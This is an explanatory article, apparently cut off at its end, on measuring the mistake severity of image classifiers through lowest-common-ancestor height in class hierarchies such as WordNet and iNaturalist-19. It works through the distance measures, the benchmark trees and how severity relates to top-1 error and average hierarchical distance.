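# Mistake severity: testing whether an image classifier's errors respect a class hierarchy

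## What mistake severity measures and where the idea came from

Mistake severity grades the errors of an image classifier, a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Ordinary scoring only checks whether the answer is right. Mistake severity also measures how far a wrong answer is from the right one in a tree of categories, where two breeds of dog are close together and a dog and a truck are far apart. Mistaking a husky for a beagle is therefore a milder error than mistaking it for a truck.

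Mistake severity is of both practical and scientific interest. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle, for which mistaking a car for a bus is better than mistaking it for a lamppost. A network's errors can also help show whether it has learned that huskies and beagles belong together.

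### From scores to a single answer

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers. Training consists of nudging those numbers until the network does well on a large set of labelled photographs. At the end of the chain comes one score for each class. The scores can be of any size, positive or negative, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum over all classes. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$,

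$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network has only three classes, and a photograph of a husky produces a score of 3 for "husky", 2 for "beagle" and 0 for "truck". The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035. The network usually predicts the class with the highest probability, here "husky". These probabilities are positive and add up to one, but the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that a network is right seven times in ten when its top probability is 0.7. This agreement between probability and accuracy is called calibration, and many networks lack it.

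Top-1 error is the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is not the labelled class. Top-5 error is more lenient, counting an image as a miss only if the labelled class is not among the five highest-scoring ones. Top-5 error became popular through the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which teams sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that, with more than a million images, it was feasible to label only one object in each. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not determine which of the two the annotators had chosen, but with five guesses it could name both.

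Neither figure depends on which wrong classes the network named. *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010) points out that under this kind of scoring, a program that cannot recognise a redshank, a wading bird, loses as much by answering "bird" as by answering "microwave", although "bird" is the more useful answer.

Standard training also ignores which wrong classes the network favours. It minimizes a loss called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. If a husky photograph gets 0.6 for "husky", the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 went to "beagle" or to "truck". The loss therefore gives the network no direct information about which classes are alike. If the network still tends to confuse related classes, that tendency must come from something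 else, most obviously the photographs themselves.

### Distance on a tree of classes

To say that one wrong answer is closer to the correct one than another, we need a structure that relates the classes, usually a tree. In a small example, the top node, "thing", branches into "animal" and "vehicle". "Animal" divides into "dog" and "cat", "dog" into "husky" and "beagle", and "cat" into "Siamese" and "Burmese". "Vehicle" divides directly into "minivan" and "truck".

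The six names at the ends of the branches are the leaves, which are the classes the classifier can predict. The nodes above them are broader categories. A leaf's ancestors are the nodes above it on the path to the top, so the ancestors of "husky" are "dog", "animal" and "thing". Any two leaves share at least one ancestor, and the most specific one they share is their lowest common ancestor, or LCA. The LCA of husky and beagle is "dog", the LCA of husky and Siamese is "animal", and the LCA of husky and truck is "thing".

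The severity of a mistake is the height of the node where the true and predicted classes meet. A node's height is the number of edges (single steps along a branch) from it down to its furthest leaf. "Dog", "cat" and "vehicle" have height 1, "animal" has height 2 and "thing" has height 3. Predicting "beagle" for a husky is therefore a mistake of severity 1, "Siamese" one of severity 2 and "truck" one of severity 3. "Truck" is only two steps below "thing", but mistaking a husky for a truck still has severity 3 because the longest path down from "thing" runs through the animals.

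Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 10 photographs out of 100, and all 10 show huskies. One classifier labels all 10 "beagle" and the other labels them all "truck". Both have a top-1 error of 10 per cent. Mistake severity is the mean LCA height over the misclassified images alone, so it is 1 for the first classifier and 3 for the second.

### From WordNet to the ImageNet challenge

Most of this work uses the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English built for the study of language. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, and links the concepts by relations. The most useful relation here is "is a", as in "a husky is a working dog". WordNet has around 80,000 such sets for nouns, and *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) set out to illustrate most of them with an average of 500 to 1,000 checked photographs each. The image collection adopted both WordNet's vocabulary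 and its hierarchy. One branch runs from mammal through placental, carnivore, canine, dog and working dog to husky, and another runs from vehicle through craft, watercraft, sailing vessel and sailboat to trimaran. The first version held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By August 2014, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, it had grown to more than 14 million images in 21,841 categories.

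WordNet was not designed around how things look, and the 2009 paper lists matching a conceptual hierarchy to a "visual" one among the questions still unexplored. The paper uses the tree to help a classifier, by counting a high score for "German shepherd" as evidence for "dog", but does not use it to grade errors.

Deng and colleagues took that step a year later, in 2010. They trained classifiers on up to 10,184 ImageNet categories, far more than anyone had tried before, and at that scale scoring answers only as right or wrong began to look crude. They measured the severity of an error by its LCA height in WordNet. For a photograph of a whipsnake, for example, the answer "sundial" has a severity of 16, whereas "ribbon snake" has a severity of 3 because it gets the species wrong but still identifies the animal as a snake.

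Because their 10,184 categories included broad ones as well as leaves, their measure did not penalize predictions more specific than the label. If a picture of a trimaran was labeled "sailboat", a classifier could answer "catamaran" without penalty, which the paper acknowledges is a limitation of labels that aren't leaves. The ImageNet challenge avoided this problem by using 1,000 classes, none of which is an ancestor of another, so each can serve as a leaf.

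The challenge began in the same year, 2010, and at first used both kinds of scoring. Under the rules that ImageNet (2010) posted, a program submitted five labels per image. The organisers scored the submission once with all wrong classes equal and once by LCA height, each time counting only the best of the five labels. The results table from ImageNet lists two entries by a team from the electronics company NEC and two universities, the first tuned for the top-5 hit rate and the second for hierarchical cost. The first had a flat cost of 0.28191 and a hierarchical cost of 2.1144; the second had 0.28192 and 2.1107. Each entry did better on the measure it was tuned for, but tuning for the hierarchy made very little difference.

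The ImageNet (2011) rules for the second contest kept both scores, changing only the hierarchical one by dividing the LCA height by the greatest height possible. From 2012 the organisers used top-5 error alone. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that top-1, top-5 and hierarchical error had all ranked the entries in the same order, and that top-5 was the simplest of the three and the best suited to the data. This was reasonable for a contest, since a second score that produces the same ranking adds work without changing the result. But the same ranking does not establish that the entries made the same kinds of mistake, and the organisers did not claim that it did.

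The timing gave the decision more weight. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the challenge with a deep neural network, with a top-5 error of 16.4 per cent against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and within a year most entrants had switched to deep networks. The Toronto team reported only top-1 and top-5 results, and later work did the same. According to *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019), this is how interest in hierarchical measures faded from image classification just as the classifiers were becoming good. Earlier, researchers in several fields that used machine learning had commonly designed and judged classifiers with a class hierarchy in mind.

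Bertinetto and colleagues at Five AI wanted to revive the subject. They took LCA height from the ImageNet papers and changed which images it was averaged over. The challenge score had covered every test image, with a zero for each correct answer, so it tended to fall whenever a program made fewer errors of any kind. This is largely why it agreed with the other rankings. The 2019 paper also reports the mean over misclassified images alone, using only the top prediction for each image. This mean is now usually called mistake severity. It can be used to test whether the remaining mistakes become milder as networks make fewer of them, a question the contest rankings had left open.

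### A test of behaviour

Computing the score requires the network's predictions on a set of test images, the correct labels, and a tree of the classes. It doesn't require access to the network's internals. The score measures whether the wrong answers are near the correct ones in a tree that people drew up, and a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy doesn't use that tree in its loss.

There are more direct ways to look for class relationships inside a network, but most of them produce a picture that someone has to interpret. Just before the final scores, a typical network has reduced each photograph to a list of several hundred numbers or more. A researcher can compress each list to two numbers and plot every photograph as a dot. If the husky dots land beside the beagle dots, viewers can disagree about whether they are close enough to mean anything and whether the closeness was there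 before the compression. Another technique is to generate an image that strongly activates one chosen unit of the network. If the result is a furry texture, someone has to judge whether the unit responds to dogs, to mammals or just to fur.

Two people with the same predictions, labels and tree will get the same severity score, whatever they hoped to find. Human judgement still enters through the tree and the labels, but both can be settled before anyone has seen an error. But if the annotators labelled a photograph "strawberry" and it also shows an apple, then "apple" counts as a mistake and adds its distance to the average, even though the answer is correct.

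Mistake severity uses only a network's outputs, so it can't show why the network made a mistake. A network might confuse huskies with malamutes because of their ears and coats, or because both breeds tend to be photographed in snow. The severity is the same in both cases, and averaging over more mistakes doesn't help distinguish them.

Mistake severity measures distance in a class hierarchy, which may not match the harm that the word "severity" suggests. Bertinetto and colleagues open their case with a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But in WordNet the first mistake has the lower LCA height, because a person and a tree are both organisms, while a lamppost is an artefact and shares only a more general category with a tree. A car maker who wanted the score to reflect danger would need a different hierarchy.

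## Choosing the hierarchy and turning it into distances

A tester has to choose a class hierarchy before measuring how severe a mistake is, and the right hierarchy depends on what the classifier is for. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a house cat. In a biological taxonomy, house cats are more closely related to jaguars than to dogs, so "jaguar" is the milder mistake for work on DNA. For a trail camera that alerts animal control to wildlife, "dog" is probably the milder mistake.

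Most researchers use one of a few trees that come with public image collections rather than building one for their own purpose. This lets them compare results, but it also means that a lexicographer or a biologist has decided which mistakes count as mild.

### The benchmark trees

Two commonly used trees come from the experiments of Bertinetto and colleagues. The taller one belongs to tieredImageNet-H, a dataset of 608 ImageNet classes whose hierarchy is a cut-down version of WordNet. Other researchers had built the original dataset to test models on classes absent from their training data, so Bertinetto and colleagues redivided the images to include every class in the training, validation and test sets. The other tree belongs to iNaturalist-19, a dataset of volunteers' photographs of 1,010 species. Its hierarchy is the biological taxonomy, with every species at the same depth.

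Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, use both and add two shallower ones. CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 everyday classes) has five levels by their count, and FGVC-Aircraft (photographs of aeroplanes) has three.

Papers report different numbers of levels for the same tree. Bertinetto and colleagues give a height of 13 for tieredImageNet-H and 8 levels for iNaturalist-19, while Sani and Anand give 12 and 7. Sani and Anand leave out the root, the node that contains every class, so the figures agree if Bertinetto and colleagues counted it. In that case, the worst possible mistake would have a severity of 12 on tieredImageNet-H and 7 on iNaturalist-19, with height measured in edges. The difference matters when dividing severity by the height of the tree, since a severity of 6 becomes 0.50 with a height of 12 but 0.46 with a height of 13.

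Raw severities from different trees are not comparable. The cross-entropy baseline of Bertinetto and colleagues had a mean severity of 6.97 on tieredImageNet-H and 2.43 on iNaturalist-19, but the second tree is much shallower, so the lower figure doesn't show that the network's mistakes were milder. Dividing by the tree heights, 12 and 7, gives 0.58 and 0.35. Even these figures are hard to compare because, as Sani and Anand point out, they also depend on how many branches each node has and how lopsided the tree is.

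### Cutting WordNet down to a tree

A concept in WordNet can have several parents, so WordNet is not a tree. It lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", and "domestic cat" under both "cat" and "domestic animal". A husky and a Siamese cat therefore have two lowest common ancestors, "carnivore" and "domestic animal", neither of which contains the other. Their LCA height is ambiguous until someone removes one of the links. Some hierarchical training methods also need exactly one path from the root to each class.

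Bertinetto and colleagues kept the longest path from each class up to the root because it makes the most distinctions. If a class had several equally long paths, they chose the one that added the fewest new nodes to the tree. They then deleted every inner node that had only one child. The root of the resulting tree was "entity", which includes abstract ideas, because WordNet places the parents of "bubble", "traffic sign" and "traffic light" among abstractions. They moved these three classes to concrete parents by hand, which changed the root to "physical entity".

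The longest-path rule places "dog" under "canine", so the lowest common ancestor of a husky and a wolf is "canine", while that of a husky and a Siamese cat is "carnivore", which is higher in the tree. A shortest-path rule would place both pets under "domestic animal", which would become their lowest common ancestor, and the husky and the wolf would share only "animal". Mistaking a husky for a wolf is therefore a milder error than mistaking it for a Siamese cat under the first rule but a worse one under the second, even with the same network and photographs. Both trees are defensible readings of WordNet, but readers can easily miss the choice between them because a paper may describe it only in an appendix.

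### Three distances on one uneven tree

With the tree fixed, there are still several ways to measure distance on it. They agree on some trees and not on others, as a small uneven example shows:

```
thing
├── animal
│   ├── mammal
│   │   ├── dog: husky, beagle
│   │   └── cat: Siamese, Burmese
│   ├── goldfish
│   └── jellyfish
└── vehicle: minivan, truck
```

Let $y$ be the true class, $\hat y$ the predicted class and $a$ their lowest common ancestor. The depth of a node is the number of edges between it and the root. LCA height is the height of $a$, as before. Path length is the number of edges on the walk from one class to the other:

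$$d(y,\hat y) = \text{depth}(y) + \text{depth}(\hat y) - 2\,\text{depth}(a)$$

A depth-based similarity uses only the depth of $a$. A larger value means that the classes are more alike, because they share a longer path from the root.

| Mistake | Lowest common ancestor | LCA height | Path length | Depth of ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky → Siamese | mammal | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| goldfish → jellyfish | animal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
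| minivan → truck | vehicle | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Confusing the goldfish with the jellyfish is more severe than confusing the husky with the Siamese under LCA height, but less severe under path length. Under the depth-based measure, the husky mistake is the least severe and the other two are equally severe.

These disagreements come from the uneven depth of the leaves. The goldfish mistake has a height of 3 only because the longest path below "animal" runs down to the dogs and cats, which aren't involved in the mistake. Path length avoids that problem but gives the mistake between the husky and the Siamese a larger distance because they are in a finely divided part of the tree. The depth-based measure rates the vehicle mistake as severe because the tree's designer put few categories above the vehicles.

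If all the leaves of a tree have the same depth $H$, all three measures rank every pair of mistakes alike, because a common ancestor of height $h$ has depth $H-h$ and gives a path length of $2h$. The choice of measure therefore does not matter on iNaturalist-19, but it can matter on a tree from WordNet.

The name "LCA distance" doesn't always refer to LCA height either. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, define it as

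$$D(\hat y, y) = f(y) - f(a)$$

where $f$ can be depth or another measure of how specific a node is. If $f$ is depth, $D$ counts only the steps up from the true class. On the small tree, calling a husky a goldfish then costs 3 and calling a goldfish a husky costs 1, an asymmetry that reflects the shape of the tree and nothing about the harm.

In their experiments, Shi and colleagues use information content for $f$ instead of depth. The motive, explained in *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024), is that depth-based scores assume nodes at the same depth are equally specific, which needn't be true. Information content measures how much a category narrows down the answer. In its simplest form, with all classes equally likely, it is $-\log_2$ of the share of classes below the node. "Vehicle" and "dog" each cover two of the eight classes in the example, so each has an information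 content of 2 bits, although their depths are 1 and 3. "Mammal" has 1 bit, "animal" about 0.4, and each individual class 3. The distance is then 2 for the husky mistake, about 2.6 for the goldfish mistake and 1 for the vehicle mistake, which ranks them in the same order as LCA height does.

The Jiang-Conrath distance also uses information content. It adds the values for the two classes and subtracts twice the value for their common ancestor. Bertinetto and colleagues tried it and report in one sentence, without giving figures, that they saw no meaningful difference from LCA height. This is some evidence that their results don't depend on the choice of height, but it doesn't cover path length, which ranks the mistakes on the small tree differently.

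### Why height works like a logarithm

If every node in a tree has two children, a node of height $h$ has $2^h$ classes below it, so each additional level of severity doubles the size of the smallest category containing both the truth and the prediction. That category has 8 classes at severity 3 and 1,024 at severity 10. For this reason, Deng and colleagues advised in 2010 that LCA height should be read as a logarithm.

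An average of heights is therefore an average of logarithms, and it can hide large differences between classifiers. Suppose all of one classifier's mistakes have severity 5, while half of another's have severity 1 and half have severity 9. Both have a mean severity of 5. In the two-child tree, the common category holds 32 classes for each of the first classifier's mistakes, but either 2 or 512 for the second's, an average of 257. Someone who cares mostly about severe mistakes would want to see the whole distribution.

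The logarithmic reading is only approximate on real trees. Once the single-child nodes are removed, every inner node of tieredImageNet-H has at least two children. If all its classes were 12 edges below the root, it would have at least 2^12 = 4,096 of them, but it has 608. Some branches must therefore end well above the bottom level. As a result, one extra unit of height can add many confusable classes in one part of the tree and very few in another.

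Single-child nodes make this worse. Suppose someone inserts "canine" between "mammal" and "dog" in the small tree, with "dog" as its only child. The classes and possible confusions stay the same, but "mammal" now has height 3 and "animal" height 4, so the severity of the husky mistake rises from 2 to 3 and that of the goldfish mistake from 3 to 4. If the extra node goes between "thing" and "vehicle" instead, no severity changes, because the longest path from the top still runs through the animals.

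This is a good reason to delete such nodes, as Bertinetto and colleagues did with WordNet. They left the biological taxonomy unchanged, so when a family has only one genus in the collection, that rank still adds a step without separating any classes. The different distances agree because all species are at the same depth, and deleting the rank would bring some species closer to the root than others.

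### Trees built from data

Many image collections have no hierarchy, so Shi and colleagues propose building one from a trained network. They average the features, the lists of numbers the network computes from each photograph, over all the photographs in a class, which gives one point per class. They then group the points with k-means, which places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Running k-means with 2 groups, then 4, then 8 and so on gives the levels of a tree. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes they use nine levels, since $2^9$ is 512 and one more doubling would exceed the number of classes. Two classes that still share a group at the 512-group level are close, and two that separate at the first split are as far apart as possible.

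Shi and colleagues used WordNet to study whether the severity of a model's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicts its accuracy on unusual ones. They then repeated the calculation with 75 clustered trees, each built from a different trained model. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, the correlation averaged 0.93 over the 75 trees, compared with 0.96 for WordNet. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that an older network had misclassified, it averaged 0.66, compared with 0.84 for WordNet.

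The paper calls the method robust, and the 75 trees do give similar results to one another. But they are less convincing as substitutes for WordNet, which had a higher correlation than even the best of them on all four collections of unusual images. The clustered trees did better (0.82 on average, against 0.58 for WordNet) only on ImageNet-v2, whose photographs look much like the originals.

Testing a network against a tree built from its own features is also circular. A network is likely to confuse classes with similar features, so its mistakes will tend to be scored as mild whatever it has learned. Using a different network to build the tree reduces the problem, but the score then measures agreement between two networks. That can be useful for comparing models on a collection without a hierarchy, though it provides little evidence of whether a network has learned categories that people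 would recognise.

### When the direction of a mistake matters

LCA height is symmetric, so calling a husky a beagle has the same severity as calling a beagle a husky. This is a serious limitation in medicine. If a classifier labels a malignant tumour benign, the patient may go untreated, while the opposite mistake leads to anxiety and perhaps a needless biopsy. A tree that splits diagnoses into "benign" and "malignant" at the root assigns both mistakes the same severity, because the root is their lowest common ancestor.

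The adjustable scoring trees of Lanus and colleagues solve a different part of the problem. The tester gives each edge a weight, with the weights on every path from root to leaf adding up to 1. One of their scores takes the total weight $R$ of the edges that the true and predicted labels share on the way down from the root, and the total weight $P$ of the edges that belong to only one of the two paths:

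$$\text{score} = \frac{R - P + 2}{3}$$

A correct leaf scores 1. Suppose "benign" and "malignant" each divide into subtypes, with a weight of 0.9 on the upper edges and 0.1 on the lower ones. Confusing two benign subtypes then scores (0.9 − 0.2 + 2)/3 = 0.9. With the weights swapped, the same mistake scores 0.1. But a mistake that crosses between the groups scores 0 in both directions, whatever the weights.

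Lanus and colleagues also define asymmetric versions, which divide this score by the best score possible for either the true label or the predicted one. For a leaf the best score is always 1, so these versions differ from the symmetric one only if inner nodes can also be labels. In that case, the choice of weights can change which model scores higher. In a trial with invented models, one that answered too broadly scored 0.89 and one that answered too specifically scored 0.74 when most of the weight was near the leaves. When most of the weight was near the root, they scored 0.96 and 0.98. The scores haven't yet been tried on real classifiers.

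A full measure of mistake severity needs a penalty for every ordered pair of labels. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) defines an evaluation measure this generally, as a function that assigns a penalty to each combination of prediction and true class. Tree distances are special cases. The 608 classes of tieredImageNet-H allow 369,056 possible mistakes, which is too many to set penalties for one by one. A tree supplies all those penalties from a few category decisions, but it gives mistaking class A for class B the same penalty as mistaking B for A.

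Recent medical work keeps the categories but makes the penalty for a mistake depend on its direction or clinical severity. Hong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Error has Its Magnitude*, arrange the possible diagnoses for microscope slides in a hierarchy and train the network at each level with a cross-entropy loss that penalises more severe mistakes more strongly. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, use just two groups, benign and malignant, and give a confusion within either group weight 1, a false alarm weight α and a missed malignancy weight β. During training, they multiply each image's cross-entropy loss by the weight of the network's current mistake.

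They tested this on photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, three of which they counted as malignant, with α at 5 and β at 20. They mainly compared their method with focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to images the network classifies poorly. The share of malignant lesions classified as benign was 39.41 per cent with focal loss and 18.24 per cent with their method, while accuracy over the seven classes fell from 80.9 to 76.1 per cent. False alarms rose from 176 to 252, according to the paper, but its error counts look unreliable because they add up to 410 mistakes with focal loss and 417 with their method, far too small a rise for a drop of almost five points in accuracy.

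Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates conclude that the asymmetry is essential. With both penalties at 10, the network still missed 32.57 per cent of the malignant lesions. But that run also had half the penalty for a missed malignancy, so some of the difference may come from the size of β rather than the asymmetry. More asymmetry is not always better. With α at 1 and β at 20, the network missed only 3.58 per cent, but it called most lesions malignant.

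## Computing severity and comparing two classifiers

Once a tester has chosen the tree and the distance, computing mistake severity is mostly counting. Comparing two classifiers that make different numbers of mistakes is harder. Papers use two averages for this, and they can rank the same pair in opposite orders.

### From predictions to a table of counts

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the LCA height of every pair of classes and store the heights in a square table, with zeros on the diagonal.
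2. Run the network on the test images and record the labelled class and the highest-scoring class for each one.
3. Look up the height for each of these pairs.
4. Count the images at each height. Those at height 0 are the correct answers.

Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and makes 20 mistakes at each height from 1 to 5. The heights sum to 20 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 300. Dividing this total by the 100 mistakes gives a mistake severity of 3.0, and dividing it by all 1,000 images gives an average hierarchical distance of 0.30.

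### Two averages of the same total

Let $N$ be the number of test images, $M$ the number of misclassified ones and $D$ the sum of the LCA heights. Correct answers have height 0, so $D$ is the same whether the sum runs over all the images or only the mistakes. Mistake severity is $D/M$, average hierarchical distance is $D/N$ and top-1 error is $M/N$. It follows that

$$\frac{D}{N} = \frac{M}{N} \times \frac{D}{M}$$

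or, in words, average hierarchical distance = top-1 error × mistake severity.

In published results, multiplying the top-1 error by the severity gives the average hierarchical distance. On tieredImageNet-H, the cross-entropy baseline of Bertinetto and colleagues had a top-1 error of 31.58 per cent and a severity of 6.97. The product is 0.3158 × 6.97 = 2.20, which matches the distance they report. On iNaturalist-19, the product is 0.4404 × 2.43 = 1.07, which also matches. When a paper averages its figures over several training runs, the product may be slightly off in the last digit.

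The identity is useful because papers use different names for the two averages. Bertinetto and colleagues call mistake severity the "hierarchical distance of a mistake". *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) calls it "mistakes severity" and calls the average over all images "hier dist@1", where "@1" means only the top prediction counts. Sani and Anand abbreviate the two to MS and AHD@1. In one figure, Karthik and colleagues label both averages "hierarchical distance@1" and distinguish them only in the caption. A reader who is unsure which average a table contains can multiply severity by top-1 error and see which column matches.

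The same check can reveal misprints. In the tieredImageNet-H results of Garg and colleagues, one network is listed with a top-1 error of 33.73 per cent, a severity of 6.93 and an average hierarchical distance of 5.02. Multiplying the error by the severity gives 2.34, the number printed in the next column, so the two entries were evidently swapped.

Sani and Anand define severity as the total distance divided by the number of false positives plus false negatives. Calling a husky a beagle is a false negative for "husky" and a false positive for "beagle", so adding both over all classes would count every mistake twice and halve the severity. But they must have divided by the number of misclassified images, because their published severities aren't halved. For their cross-entropy network on iNaturalist-19, an error of 29.14 per cent times a severity of 2.23 gives 0.65, the average distance in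 their table.

### Extra mistakes can lower the severity

In the table below, A is the network from the first example, and B and C are two invented classifiers tested on the same 1,000 images.

| LCA height | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 900 | 800 | 950 |
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Total distance | 300 | 400 | 250 |
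| Mistake severity | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Average hierarchical distance | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

B makes the same number of mistakes as A at every height from 2 to 5, and confuses 100 more images with a sibling class. B is therefore worse, yet its mistake severity is lower, at 2.0 against 3.0 for A. Its average hierarchical distance is higher, at 0.40 against 0.30.

Karthik and colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2021. Suppose a network makes $m$ mistakes with a total distance of $d_h$, and another network makes the same mistakes plus $n$ more, with a total distance of $d_l$. The severity of the second network is lower whenever the extra mistakes are milder on average than the original ones:

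$$\frac{d_h + d_l}{m + n} < \frac{d_h}{m} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \frac{d_l}{n} < \frac{d_h}{m}$$

The extra mistakes can lower the mean severity without being especially mild. If the original mean is 3.0, adding mistakes of height 2 would also lower it.

By the same arithmetic, a network's severity can rise when its accuracy improves. If an engineer corrected B's 100 extra sibling confusions and changed nothing else, its severity would rise from 2.0 to 3.0, because the average would no longer include those mild mistakes.

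Karthik and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They trained some with soft labels, which give part of the target probability to classes near the true one, and others with hierarchical cross-entropy, which weights the steps down the tree differently. They plotted histograms of the number of mistakes at each LCA height for these networks and a cross-entropy baseline. On both tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist-19, the networks trained with the hierarchy made severe mistakes about as often as the baseline and mild ones much more often. Mild mistakes increased as the training settings followed the hierarchy more closely. When they averaged distance over all images instead, the networks with the lowest severity had the highest average, and no earlier method clearly beat cross-entropy.

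Garg and colleagues report how often each network's species prediction falls in the right genus, the right family and so on up the tree of iNaturalist-19, which is enough to compute one such histogram. Their cross-entropy network predicted the right genus for 85.18 per cent of the images and the right species for 63.56 per cent. The difference, 21.62 per cent, is the share of images with a mistake of height 1. Repeating the subtraction at each level gives the shares for the other heights. The table compares this network with one trained on soft labels with β = 4, a setting that moves a lot of the target probability away from the true class. All figures are percentages of the test images.

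| LCA height | Cross-entropy | Soft labels, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 63.56 | 25.30 |
| 1 (same genus) | 21.62 | 55.58 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 6.85 | 9.72 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 2.48 | 2.11 |

Garg and colleagues give the severity as 2.39 for cross-entropy and 1.82 for soft labels. The lower figure appears to come mainly from extra confusions within a genus, which rise from about a fifth of all images with cross-entropy to more than half with soft labels. Mistakes of height 5 or more affect almost the same share of images, 4.84 per cent with cross-entropy and 4.83 per cent with soft labels. With soft labels, the share falls slightly at height 7, from 2.48 to 2.11 per cent, but rises at height 4.

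The cross-entropy network made 14,846 mistakes with a total distance of 35,458, for a mean severity of 2.39. The soft-label network made 30,432 mistakes with a total distance of 55,241. Its mean severity is lower because it made 15,586 more mistakes but added only 19,783 units of distance, or about 1.27 per additional mistake.

Sani and Anand report an even more extreme comparison on iNaturalist-19. Soft labels with β = 4 have an accuracy of 22.66 per cent and a severity of 2.06, while cross-entropy has an accuracy of 70.86 per cent and a severity of 2.23. If we compared only severity, we would choose the soft-label network, even though it misclassifies more than three-quarters of the images. Sani and Anand warn that severity should only be compared alongside accuracy. Their example from the same table is Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler's method, which has a severity of 1.99 but an accuracy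 of only 37.37 per cent.

However, the soft-label and cross-entropy results come from different setups. Sani and Anand trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy themselves. They copied the soft-label result from Garg and colleagues, who used the smaller ResNet-18 and also applied conditional risk minimisation, a decision rule that picks the class with the lowest expected distance. The table above gives the matched comparison without that rule. Soft labels have an accuracy of 25.30 per cent and a severity of 1.82, while cross-entropy has an accuracy of 63.56 per cent and a severity of 2.39. The accuracy gap is smaller in this comparison, and soft labels have an even larger advantage in severity, but cross-entropy has the lower average over all images, at 0.87 against 1.36.

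### The average over all images mostly tracks accuracy

To fix this, Karthik and colleagues recommend averaging hierarchical distance over all images. This average correctly ranks A above B, but Garg and colleagues object that a network can get a good score by making few mistakes, however severe they are. For example, suppose a classifier C makes only 50 mistakes, all at height 5, the worst possible. Its average hierarchical distance is 0.25, lower than A's 0.30, although it makes two and a half times as many mistakes at that height.

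This is a fault only if LCA height is a poor measure of harm. If a mistake of height 5 did five times as much harm as one of height 1, C would do less total harm than A, and the average would correctly rank C first. But testers rarely have evidence for that ratio. Harm may rise much faster than height, because the number of confusable classes can double with each level.

In practice, the average over all images adds little to top-1 error. Bertinetto and colleagues plotted the two against each other for all their methods, and the points lay almost on a straight line. The average is the product of top-1 error and severity, so it mostly follows top-1 error when severity varies little. In their tests on tieredImageNet-H, severity ranged only from 6.58 to 6.98, while top-1 error ranged from 31.58 to 41.53 per cent.

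The two averages can also disagree when the networks perform similarly. On tieredImageNet-H, the hierarchical network of Sani and Anand had a severity of 6.70, against 6.95 for cross-entropy. Its accuracy was lower, at 72.22 per cent against 73.63, and its average hierarchical distance was slightly higher, at 1.86 against 1.83. A reader needs the counts of mistakes at each height to tell whether the network turned some severe mistakes into mild ones or mainly added mild ones.

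A good way to use the counts is to add them up from the severe end, giving the number of mistakes of height 5, of height 4 or more, and so on. If one classifier has no more mistakes than another at any of these thresholds, it is at least as good under every penalty that rises with height, so we don't have to decide how much worse a mistake of height 5 is than one of height 1.

| Mistakes of height at least | A | B | C |
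|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

A is never worse than B, so no such penalty could justify choosing B. The choice between A and C depends on the application, because C makes fewer mistakes overall but more of height 4 and above. The columns add up to 300, 400 and 250, the total distances given earlier. Average hierarchical distance is therefore the equally weighted sum of the error rates at all thresholds. On iNaturalist-19, where all species are at the same depth, these are the error rates for species, genus, family and the broader ranks.

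Neither of Garg and colleagues' two networks is better at every threshold on this test. The soft-label network makes slightly fewer mistakes of height 5 or more, 6 or more, and 7, but it makes more at every lower threshold. Someone who cared only about the most severe mistakes could choose it, but it gets the species wrong for three images out of four.

### What a random answer would score

A severity of 2.0 means little without knowing what careless guessing would score on the same tree. Take a tree with eight classes in which every inner node has two children. For any photograph, one wrong class is at height 1, two are at height 2 and four are at height 3. A wrong answer chosen uniformly at random therefore has a mean height of

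$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 4 \times 3}{7} = \frac{17}{7} \approx 2.43$$

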